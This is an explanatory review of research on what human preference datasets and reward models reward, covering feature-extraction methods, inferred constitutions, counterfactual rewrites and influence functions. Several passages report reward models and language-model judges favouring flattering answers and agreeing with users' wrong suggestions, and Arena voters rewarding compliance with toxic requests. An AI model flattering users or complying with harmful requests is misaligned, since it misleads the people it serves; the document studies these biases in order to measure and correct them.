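Take a pair from Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta collected from paid annotators. A user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event. Answer A suggests a black tuxedo with a white shirt and bow tie. Answer B says that sustainability should come first even at formal events, and recommends renting or buying second-hand. The annotator chose A. One of the SAE's features for this dataset is an emphasis on sustainability, and its value here is negative because B has more of it. Suppose the value is −2, or two standard deviations. The coefficient b for this feature averages −0.28 across annotators, so b·z is 0.56. If the answers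 are equally long, the predicted chance that A wins is σ(0.56), or about 64%. (The constant a is close to zero because the researchers put the answers in random order.)

They also report a simpler figure, which is how much an answer's predicted win rate changes when it has more of a feature than the other answer instead of less. For sustainability, the change is −34 percentage points. Because the order of the answers is random, the two win rates are about equally far from 50%, so the answer that emphasises sustainability more is predicted to win about 33% of the time and the other about 67%.

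Movva and colleagues think these annotators disfavoured answers that mentioned sustainability mainly because it had little to do with the questions. A user who wanted help building a website, for example, got an answer that began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically left or centre. Politics does seem to play some part, because the size of the effect varied with annotators' political views. But if a model trained on this data avoided environmental topics even when they mattered, much of the cause would be the response pool, in which answers repeatedly raised the subject when nobody had asked about it.

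### How much of the labels the features explain

To find out how much the features miss, the researchers used them to predict people's choices and compared the results with those of a reward model trained on the same data. They measured both by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672 across five datasets, and the reward model averaged 0.766.

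| Dataset | Source of the labels | Features | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Votes by visitors | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | About 1,500 recruited participants | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | About 3,600 paid annotators | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | Upvotes on people's comments | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| hh-rlhf | 115 crowdworkers, 28 of whom made most of the labels | 0.587 | 0.789 |

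On Arena, the features account for 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on hh-rlhf. A list of these features therefore leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from hh-rlhf.

One likely reason is that the embeddings cover only the answers. The same sentence can be a helpful reply to one question and an evasion of another. Sharma and colleagues used features that GPT-4 judged with the question in view, and these predicted the helpfulness labels in hh-rlhf about as well as a reward model did. But when Movva and colleagues combined the embeddings of the prompt and the answers in a separate test on hh-rlhf, AUC rose only from 0.647 to 0.674. If the prompt does explain the gap, using it will take a better method than combining embeddings in this way.

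Leaving out the prompt matters most for flattery. An answer that calls an argument convincing may be flattery or an honest judgement, depending on what the user said and whether the argument is sound. None of the published features describes agreement with the user's stated view, but annotators may still favour it, because the method would probably miss such a preference. The method also can't show whether people put style before accuracy. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

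Community Alignment offers another check, because many of its annotators explained their choices in writing. One person chose an answer about a cycling route because "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". GPT-5 compared 5,000 such explanations with the features active in each pair. The method had found these features without using the explanations. At least one active feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. Broad descriptions can easily match by chance, so only the 27-point difference supports the method. GPT-5 also counted a match whenever the topic was the same, even if the annotator disliked what the feature described.

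### What the response pool lets people express

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the features on which a dataset's answers differ, from expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer people chose. Finding measurable preferences requires only the first two steps of their method, so a developer can check a set of answers before paying anyone to label it.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the pool of answers matters. Annotators for both had the same instruction, to hold conversations guided by their values. For PRISM, four models from a set of 21 independently answered each opening prompt. For Community Alignment, a single Llama model wrote all four opening answers. It wrote three of them together, under an instruction to represent diverse values, and the other without that instruction.

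The features showed that PRISM's answers varied in style, tone and willingness to engage, such as whether the model discussed abortion or declined to. Community Alignment's answers were similar in style but varied in content, such as whether they recommended luxury, community activities or technology. We can therefore learn from PRISM what people think of refusals, but little about their taste for eco-friendly travel, and the reverse is true of Community Alignment. This difference probably comes mainly from the pools, but the prompts also differed, since some of Community Alignment's were written in advance while PRISM's participants chose their own.

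Using many models does not guarantee a varied pool of answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday requests. The answers leaned towards different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models, and nearly all of the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. On average, four answers drawn from one model included one that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

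The team then tested whether training could pass on a preference when the pool of answers hardly varied. They had GPT-4o label answers to PRISM's prompts by a single rule, such as always choosing the more traditional answer. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers barely changed, and they did little better than chance when compared with the same models before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on answers that one model had written to be diverse won about 70–90% of these comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, so the figures measure how well the models learned each value as GPT-4o applies it, which may differ from how a person would.

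Here the labels followed a completely consistent preference, yet models trained on them showed almost no sign of it. A model's lack of a habit is therefore weak evidence that its annotators didn't want that habit.

### What the labels reward, and where they conflict

Several expressed preferences bear directly on formatting and hedging. The figures below are changes in win rate with length held constant.

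| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold text) | +19 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of a list | −48 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
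| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

The Arena result for formatting (+19) is much larger than LMSYS's estimates. After controlling for length, LMSYS found that lists, bold text and headings each added less than one point. The two regressions measure formatting differently and use different sets of votes. LMSYS also adjusted for the strength of each model, which WIMHF does not, so +19 is probably too high an estimate of how much voters like formatting itself.

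Community Alignment has enough choices per person to show how people differ. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate coefficient for each annotator and assumed that the coefficients follow a bell curve. The coefficient for prose instead of lists had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, by far the largest spread of any feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, which is consistent with zero being about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. A model trained on the pooled labels would learn to write lists for everyone, and its behaviour would not show that some annotators prefer prose.

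The results don't suggest that people generally reward hedging. Arena voters, Reddit users and hh-rlhf's crowdworkers all leaned towards direct answers. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the user's circumstances made almost no difference (+1). PRISM's participants, who often discussed contentious subjects such as religion, liked balance but disliked answers that took no position. A model that weighs both sides of the abortion debate may have learned this from people like them, but that would not explain why it also hedges when asked about a pumpkin and a cannonball.

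The result for hh-rlhf seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that chosen answers in the whole dataset were indirect slightly more often than rejected ones, but the two analyses probably measured different things. When Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis with another embedding model, the corresponding feature described answers that express confusion or a lack of knowledge. A crowdworker could easily reject a confused reply and still choose a tactful, indirect one. "Hedging" in such a list could refer to either kind of answer, so readers need to check the pairs to see which one it describes.

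The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had properly refused a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly preferred the other model's answer, which often complied. Reversing the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs made a reward model trained on them safer. In hh-rlhf, where half the task was to pick the less harmful answer, crowdworkers preferred the refusal. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of human labels on safety, answers that fulfilled a harmful request had a win rate 34 points lower.

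To compare other preferences across datasets, the researchers had GPT-5 mini check 10,000 pairs from each for the same list of features. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena but less likely in hh-rlhf. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked most. Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and drawbacks, while Community Alignment's annotators did not.

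Developers often train on several of these datasets together. Suppose a reward model learns from equal numbers of Arena and hh-rlhf pairs and can't distinguish requests from the two datasets. Refusals win about 35% of the time in Arena and 57% in hh-rlhf, so the reward model will learn that they win about 46% of the time, a mild dislike of refusing that neither group of annotators has. A reward model that can distinguish the requests could learn both preferences, and the finished model would then refuse or comply depending on how a request is worded. In both cases, the annotators had no shared preference that an outsider could recover from the model's behaviour.

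### Compressing the labels into written principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) ask a language model for explanations directly instead of using embeddings. In Constitutional AI, a model labels answers by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Their method, ICAI, does the reverse and infers the principles from the labels. Given a pair of answers and its label, a language model proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar principles, keep one from each group and have a model apply it to every pair, either voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. They discard principles that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs or don't help predict the labels. The best remaining principles form the constitution.

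The researchers test a constitution, a set of principles derived from labelled pairs, by giving it to a language model and measuring how many of the original labels the model reproduces. High agreement proves little if the model would have chosen the same answers anyway, so they also reversed every label in a version of AlpacaEval in which four people had labelled each pair. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, so the principles carried information that GPT-4o's own preferences did not.

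The researchers also looked for principles that suggest a bias, and had GPT-4o mini apply them to about 13,000 human-labelled pairs of answers. The figures show how often each principle matched the human choice, among pairs where it applied.

| Principle: choose the answer that … | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| provides a numbered list | 62.3% | 71.6% |
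| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| emphasises neutrality over providing information | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The first result is close to the 56% that LMSYS's regression implies for longer answers. The principle's wording makes the result sound worse than it is. GPT-4o mini marked the principle as relevant to 97% of pairs. Those pairs can't all have contained an overly long answer, so the model was probably just choosing the longer one. The figure for lists doesn't control for length, so some of it may arise because answers with lists tend to be longer.

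Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from each method on each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of ICAI's. On Arena, ICAI missed the preferences for Markdown and for unsafe answers, and tended to produce broad principles about creativity and clarity. Movva and colleagues developed WIMHF themselves, but they also found that each method picks up some preferences the other misses. A related toolkit, *Feedback Forensics* (2025), measures both the personality traits that datasets such as PRISM and Arena encourage and the traits of finished models, so a user can look for the same trait in both.

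A list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose a list favours concise answers, complete answers and answers with examples. By majority vote, a long, complete answer with examples wins two to one, but a language model applying the list might give brevity the most weight for that question. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on PRISM, Arena and AlpacaEval. With the same principles, a language model and a majority vote chose the same answer only 73% of the time. The language model matched the original labels slightly more often (64.5% against 60.7%), perhaps because it used its own preferences where the list had gaps.

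Models also disagree about what a single principle means. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same answer about 73% of the time, while one model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%, but did little to improve agreement between models. A developer who finds "prefers thorough answers" in such a list should therefore check it with a second model before rewriting any guidelines.

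Even a stable principle may not be the one annotators used. Findeis and colleagues stress that several quite different constitutions can explain the same labels equally well, and that a list without harmful principles doesn't prove the data is free of bias. They still consider an undesirable principle worth investigating if it fits the labels, because a reward model could learn it even if no annotator had it in mind.

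### Asking the people who chose

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ask annotators whether the explanations their method produces are right, a check missing from the previous two methods. Before anyone has chosen between the options, a language model lists reasons someone might pick each one and condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The model then scores the options on each dimension, and the researchers find the direction in the embeddings that best matches those scores. A preference model that uses only these directions can't attribute a choice to an irrelevant difference between the options.

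In two experiments, about 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and another 449 chose between films, making 20 choices each. Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random directions improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

After each choice, some participants also saw what the model had inferred about them, such as that they like emotional depth, and could confirm or remove each inference. This improved predictions by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas. For films it did not improve them (−0.7 points), but participants clearly preferred the description of their tastes that used their corrections. People can therefore prefer a description of their tastes that predicts their choices no better, so the written explanations in Community Alignment should be treated with caution too. Letting participants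 adjust the strength of each inference improved predictions in both domains, by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but did not test them on people. These captured only 6% of the variation among answers, compared with 15–17% for dilemmas, films and wines, and overlapped more with one another.

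## Testing whether the reward model exaggerates its annotators

Even a full description of the labels doesn't show what a reward model has learned from them, because the model may not fit them exactly. The calculations so far assumed that it does, and the theory of Shapira and colleagues likewise sets aside noise in small samples and the limits of the reward model. Suppose strained annotators choose one kind of answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, to borrow a figure from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. A reward model that fit the labels exactly would score that answer 0.12 higher, but a real one might score it a point higher. Anyone working backwards from the finished model would then conclude that annotators chose such answers 73% of the time, and would blame them for a bias that mostly arose after labelling.

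*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post, gives a possible example. It examines a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices in hh-rlhf and identifies a feature that responds to the phrase "I don't know". Switching the feature off raised one answer's score by 1.2. A reader then counted the phrase in the training data. In 165 pairs only the chosen answer contained it, and in 230 only the rejected answer did, which would justify a penalty of about 0.33. The comparison is rough, because the 1.2 comes from one of the answers that the feature affected most, and answers containing the phrase may have had other faults.

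The reward model also gave low scores to answers with web links, but here the labels strongly favoured answers without them too. Links appeared only in the chosen answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940. Telling the two situations apart requires measuring both the reward model and the labels.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

The simplest measurement compares a reward model's average score for answers that have a feature with its average for answers that lack it. The difference also reflects everything that accompanies the feature in the data. Counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ only in the feature, avoid this problem in principle. Language models can write them in bulk, but a model told to change one thing usually changes others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for these unintended changes by having the model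 rewrite each answer twice.

Whether a film review begins with a vowel should hardly affect its score. In one test, the researchers misspelled words in the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change only the openings. It also corrected the spelling. One review that began "It wsa great" scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began "Great to see", scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the misspellings, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference, zero.

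In general, let y′ be the first rewrite of an answer, with the feature reversed, and y″ the second, with the feature restored. The estimated effect of the feature is

r(y″) − r(y′) if the original answer has the feature

r(y′) − r(y″) if it does not

and RATE averages these differences over many answers. The original's own score never enters the calculation. As the researchers misspelled more words, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

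The method assumes that accidental changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the feature. GPT-4o corrects spelling whatever the instruction, so the first assumption holds for spelling. It is less safe for length, because a model has to invent material, some of it perhaps wrong, to lengthen an answer but not to shorten one.

On several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than comparing averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simpler method. The strong correlation between reward and length on WebGPT may likewise overstate the effect of length, although training on that reward did make answers much longer.

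### The same pairs for people and models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave the same counterfactual pairs to people and to models. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones), with 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-technology research, where a vague answer is clearly worse. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote them twice, following RATE.

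Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Most were crowdworkers from Britain and the United States, but the vagueness questions needed expertise, so the researchers judged those themselves. They had already described vagueness as a flaw, which may have influenced their choices.

The team then tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three language models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used two measures:

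- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model favours the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed least on structure, at about 15% of pairs. The models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people favoured it about as often. Human support for formatting was much stronger here than the Arena votes suggested, perhaps because a list stands out more when little else differs between two answers.

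The reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but people favoured it in only 33.7%. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which tends to produce padding. Voters on Chatbot Arena chose the longer answer slightly more often than not, so they may have been rewarding the extra content in long answers rather than length itself.

Miscalibration was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models did in 47.5%. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models agreed with people about jargon no more often than chance would predict.

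Some of the disagreement comes from the human judges. The researchers scored agreement among the three judges as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. Three people choosing between the versions at random would average 75%, or a little less if they sometimes called a tie. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so the majority vote on those pairs is a weak standard for judging a reward model. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

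Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with people's choices and with those of a strong reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. The opposite signs matter more than the sizes, because a reward model that only exaggerated people's tastes would have a larger correlation with the same sign. The human average also combines a liking for structure with a dislike of padding and jargon.

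The reward models favoured the flattering version less often than people did, but the three language models acting as judges favoured it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge could introduce a preference for flattery that these crowdworkers did not have.

### Whose labels the reward models learned from

The crowdworkers in this test had not labelled the reward models' training data, so a model could disagree with them without exaggerating its training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also examined the labels on 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Both features correlated positively with the labels. For length, flattery and vagueness, the correlation with the labels was close to the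 correlation with the crowdworkers' judgements.

Most of these labels are not human preferences, although the paper calls them that. All four reward models were trained on a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward*.

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
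| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human annotators |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Listed as human, but mainly GPT-4 |

ArmoRM scored five answers to each Magpie prompt, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. The entry for WildGuardMix needs correcting. According to Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, people labelled its test set, but GPT-4 checked the labels in the training set, which is the part Skywork used, and people audited only 500 items. Liu and colleagues then applied a rule that prefers refusals for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones. Human annotators therefore compared the answers in only about 9% of the collection. (The four reward models learned from a slightly smaller version, without some 5,000 of the Magpie pairs, which barely changes the proportions.)

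The 65.5% and 54.4% therefore mostly reflect the preferences of ArmoRM and GPT-4. An outsider who traced a chatbot's jargon to this collection could attribute little of it to human annotators.

A skew larger than the labels' preference doesn't prove exaggeration either, because skew ignores how large the difference in score is. A reward model that fitted a 54.4% preference for jargon exactly would score the jargon version 0.18 higher. If nothing else affected the score, it would favour that version in every pair, giving a skew of 100%. The actual skew was 47.5%, so there is no sign that these reward models exaggerated the labels' preference for jargon. The new judges tended to prefer answers without jargon, unlike the labels, although technical answers in the training data may also have been better in other ways. Measuring exaggeration would require comparing the reward gap on counterfactual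 pairs with the log-odds in the labels.

### Repair with added examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with more counterfactual examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena, reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

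Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, though these changes could also be due to chance. Some overcorrection is likely because the added pairs always put the feature in the rejected answer. This trains the reward model to penalize the feature even where people like it, as they did with structure. Tie training, with its random labels, would instead push the effect of the feature towards zero. The team did not train a chatbot on the repaired reward models, so the effect on a finished model's habits is unknown.

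This repair works only for features that someone has thought to list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. It tests each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. GPT-4o's reasons passed both tests only 35–38% of the time, and the trained explainers' passed 38–48%, so a plausible explanation of what a reward model favours is more likely to fail than to pass. He and colleagues rewrite each answer only once, so a rewrite may accidentally improve something else, such as spelling. That would help a reason pass the first test but make it more likely to fail the second, so requiring both gives some protection.

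Other methods do not change the training data. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the final weights that turn a reward model's internal state into a score, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five style biases during scoring. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing a bias shifts training pressure to other features that correlate with quality. It also cites evidence that balancing the data for length more than doubled errors on prompts where annotators wanted a longer answer.

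### Biases that persist in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with right answers of about 170 or 480 words. An unbiased reward model would pick the right answer equally often at either length. The DeBERTa model picked it more often when it was long, but several of the newer models picked it more often when it was short. Their developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. If a chatbot trained with such a reward model were terse, its terseness would reflect the developers' correction rather than the annotators' taste.

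All five reward models penalised hedging. When the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before right answers, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Between two wrong answers, every model scored the confident one higher. These tests used questions with known answers, so they help explain overconfidence about facts but not evasive personal advice.

For flattery, the team kept only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a suggestion from the user.

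| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, whose labels come partly from people and partly from models, but they start from different language models. Their rates of agreement with wrong suggestions still range from 24% to 43%. Differences in the labels can't account for that range, so the starting model must matter, whether through its size or through what it learned earlier. (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) pursues the second possibility.)

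Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias from inside the reward models. They averaged a model's internal vectors for answers with a feature, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from the vector h of every new answer:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the biases for length, hedging and the order of multiple-choice options. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the general test, stayed within a percentage point of its original 70.1%. The length correction also carried over to choosing the best of 64 answers, where the average correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

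Flattery was hard to correct this way. Removing its direction made the reward models agree less with wrong suggestions, but also less with right ones. A preference for answers that resemble a particular language model's style was also hard to correct. That preference was weak on average, with correlations of about 0.1, but the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

### Reading the lesson from inside the model

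In principle, researchers could learn what feedback rewarded by examining the tuned model's internal state. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this, using a known reward, in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They tuned three small models to continue film reviews, rewarding each continuation with the sum of its words' ratings. The ratings came from a public list in which ten people had scored each word from very negative to very positive. The team then trained a probe, a simple regression on SAE features from the tuned model, to recover each word's rating.

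The recovered ratings barely matched the true ones. The rank correlation was between 0.02 and 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match, and only the highest figure was statistically significant. The probes usually got the sign right, but one rated "precious" −0.81 when the true rating was 2.7. The probes were at least 99.8% accurate at the easier task of separating rewarded from penalised text in models tuned with DPO to be helpful or toxic. However, a model that had never seen the feedback might also represent toxic and harmless text differently, so this accuracy may not be a result of the tuning. Probing the same models before tuning would have tested this.

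Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model instead of searching for them afterwards. An SAE converts the internal state halfway through a Llama 3 model into a few active features z, and the score is a weighted sum:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each weight w shows whether a feature raises or lowers the score. The researchers trained this model on the same mostly machine-labelled Skywork collection. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of safe answers to safety questions and barely affected other scores. *SAFER* (2025) similarly uses an SAE to find safety features in an existing reward model.

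The features have exact weights but inexact names. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as concerning ethics, privacy and communication, but one of the sentences that activated it was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The positive weight may therefore partly reward a stock closing line, which a developer who read only the description would miss.

A reader of the blog post on hh-rlhf asked whether developers can learn more from SAEs than they already do by reading high-scoring answers, guessing at a pattern and editing answers to test the guess. The author had not compared the two approaches, but replied that developers can at least use SAE features to notice when an edit has accidentally changed something else that affects the score.

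## Tracing a habit to particular training pairs

A developer who knows what a dataset or reward model favours on average still has to find the pairs responsible, often among several hundred thousand. Training data attribution methods score each training example by how much it contributed to a given behaviour. There are two main families for preference data. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test case would change if one pair counted for slightly more in training. Activation methods compare the direction in which the model's behaviour shifted with the direction in which each pair pushes it.

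### Influence functions

Suppose a developer trains a reward model, then trains it again with a small extra weight ε on one pair, d. The parameters θ settle at slightly different values, which changes the loss on a separate set of validation pairs. The influence of d is the rate at which that loss changes as ε grows from zero:

influence(d) = −∇L_val(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d, θ)

The gradient ∇ℓ(d, θ) measures how the loss on pair d changes with each parameter, and ∇L_val(θ) measures the same for the validation pairs. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive influence means that giving d more weight would make the reward model worse on the validation pairs.

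For example, a reward model might have a single parameter w, the extra score it gives the longer answer. If the longer answer won in 600 of its 1,000 training pairs, w settles at ln(600/400), or 0.41. In the validation pairs, the shorter answer always won. At this w, the validation gradient is 0.6 and H is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A training pair that the longer answer won has a gradient of −0.4, so its influence is −0.6 × (−0.4)/0.24 = +1. A pair that the shorter answer won has a gradient of 0.6 and an influence of −1.5. Dropping one pair amounts to setting ε to −1/1,000, so removing one of the 600 pairs should lower the validation loss by 0.001. Retraining without that pair gives the same decrease.

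All 600 pairs get the same score in this example. A real reward model has enough parameters for their scores to differ, but each score still measures only how a label affects the validation loss, not why the annotator chose it.

H is the main computational burden because it has a row and a column for every parameter. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) adjusted only 42 million parameters added to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but H would still have had more than a quadrillion entries. They used an approximation called DataInf, which needs only dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds. DataInf's worst-case error grows with the size of the model's layers, and its actual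 error on a large model can't be measured because nobody can compute the exact answer.

### Detecting planted errors

To test whether influence scores can find biased labels, Min and colleagues planted some in the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, drawing 15,000 pairs for each experiment. To create a length bias, they took a fifth of the pairs and switched the label wherever the shorter answer had won, which changed 6.56% of all labels. To create a flattery bias, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how flattering every answer was from 1 to 5. They then switched the label wherever the chosen answer was less flattering by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17%.

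The validation sets defined good behaviour. One contained 2,629 pairs in which crowdworkers had chosen the shorter answer, and the other contained 171 in which they had chosen the less flattering one. A high influence score marked a training pair as working against shorter or less flattering answers.

The influence scores separated switched from unswitched labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, where 0.5 is chance. Simpler detectors, based on a pair's distance from the validation pairs or on the reward model's uncertainty, reached about 0.6. GPT-4o and Gemini also judged which answer was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores caught 5.3% more of the length errors than GPT-4o and 14.8% more of the flattery errors.

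The length result is less impressive than it looks, because the longer answer is the chosen one in every switched pair. A rule that flagged every pair in which the longer answer was chosen would catch every planted error. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer in 57% of the validation pairs, and if the training labels favour longer answers at a similar rate, the rule would also flag about 61% of the unswitched pairs. Its AUC would then be about 0.70, better than the simpler detectors. The influence scores do better than this rule, so they must reflect something besides which answer is longer.

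Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original labels and had people recheck the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores for concise answers.

| Result of the recheck | 100 top-scoring pairs | 100 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Label right | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

This is better evidence than the planted errors, because the mistakes are real. The scores should still guide a review rather than replace one, because a developer who automatically switched all 100 labels would correct 47 and introduce 38 new errors.

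The method worked with as few as 50 validation pairs, but they had to resemble the training data. When the team took them from HelpSteer2, another set of human labels, the AUC fell to 0.620. The developer also has to suspect a particular habit already to choose the validation pairs. After the team switched the labels with harmful scores and retrained the reward model, its accuracy on the validation sets improved, but this is weak confirmation because the team had used the same sets to decide which labels to switch.

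### Attributing changes in a finished model

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) asked which pairs changed the behaviour of the language model itself. They used about 100,000 pairs from hh-rlhf to train three Pythia models and one Llama model, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers (SFT), then applied either reinforcement learning with a reward model or DPO.

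On average, the models became 150% more likely to agree with stereotypes, 25% less accurate on a test of truthfulness and 12% more likely to reveal private information. They became 31% better at recognising that an action was wrong, and their toxicity hardly changed.

SFT caused most of the first two changes. At that stage, a model learns only from chosen answers, so it learns to copy the chosen answer even when both answers in the pair were bad. In one pair, a user asks whether a stereotype about blonde people is true, and the chosen answer states that some stereotypes are well-founded. The rejected answer is hardly better, so the model would have had a poor example to imitate whichever one the crowdworker picked.

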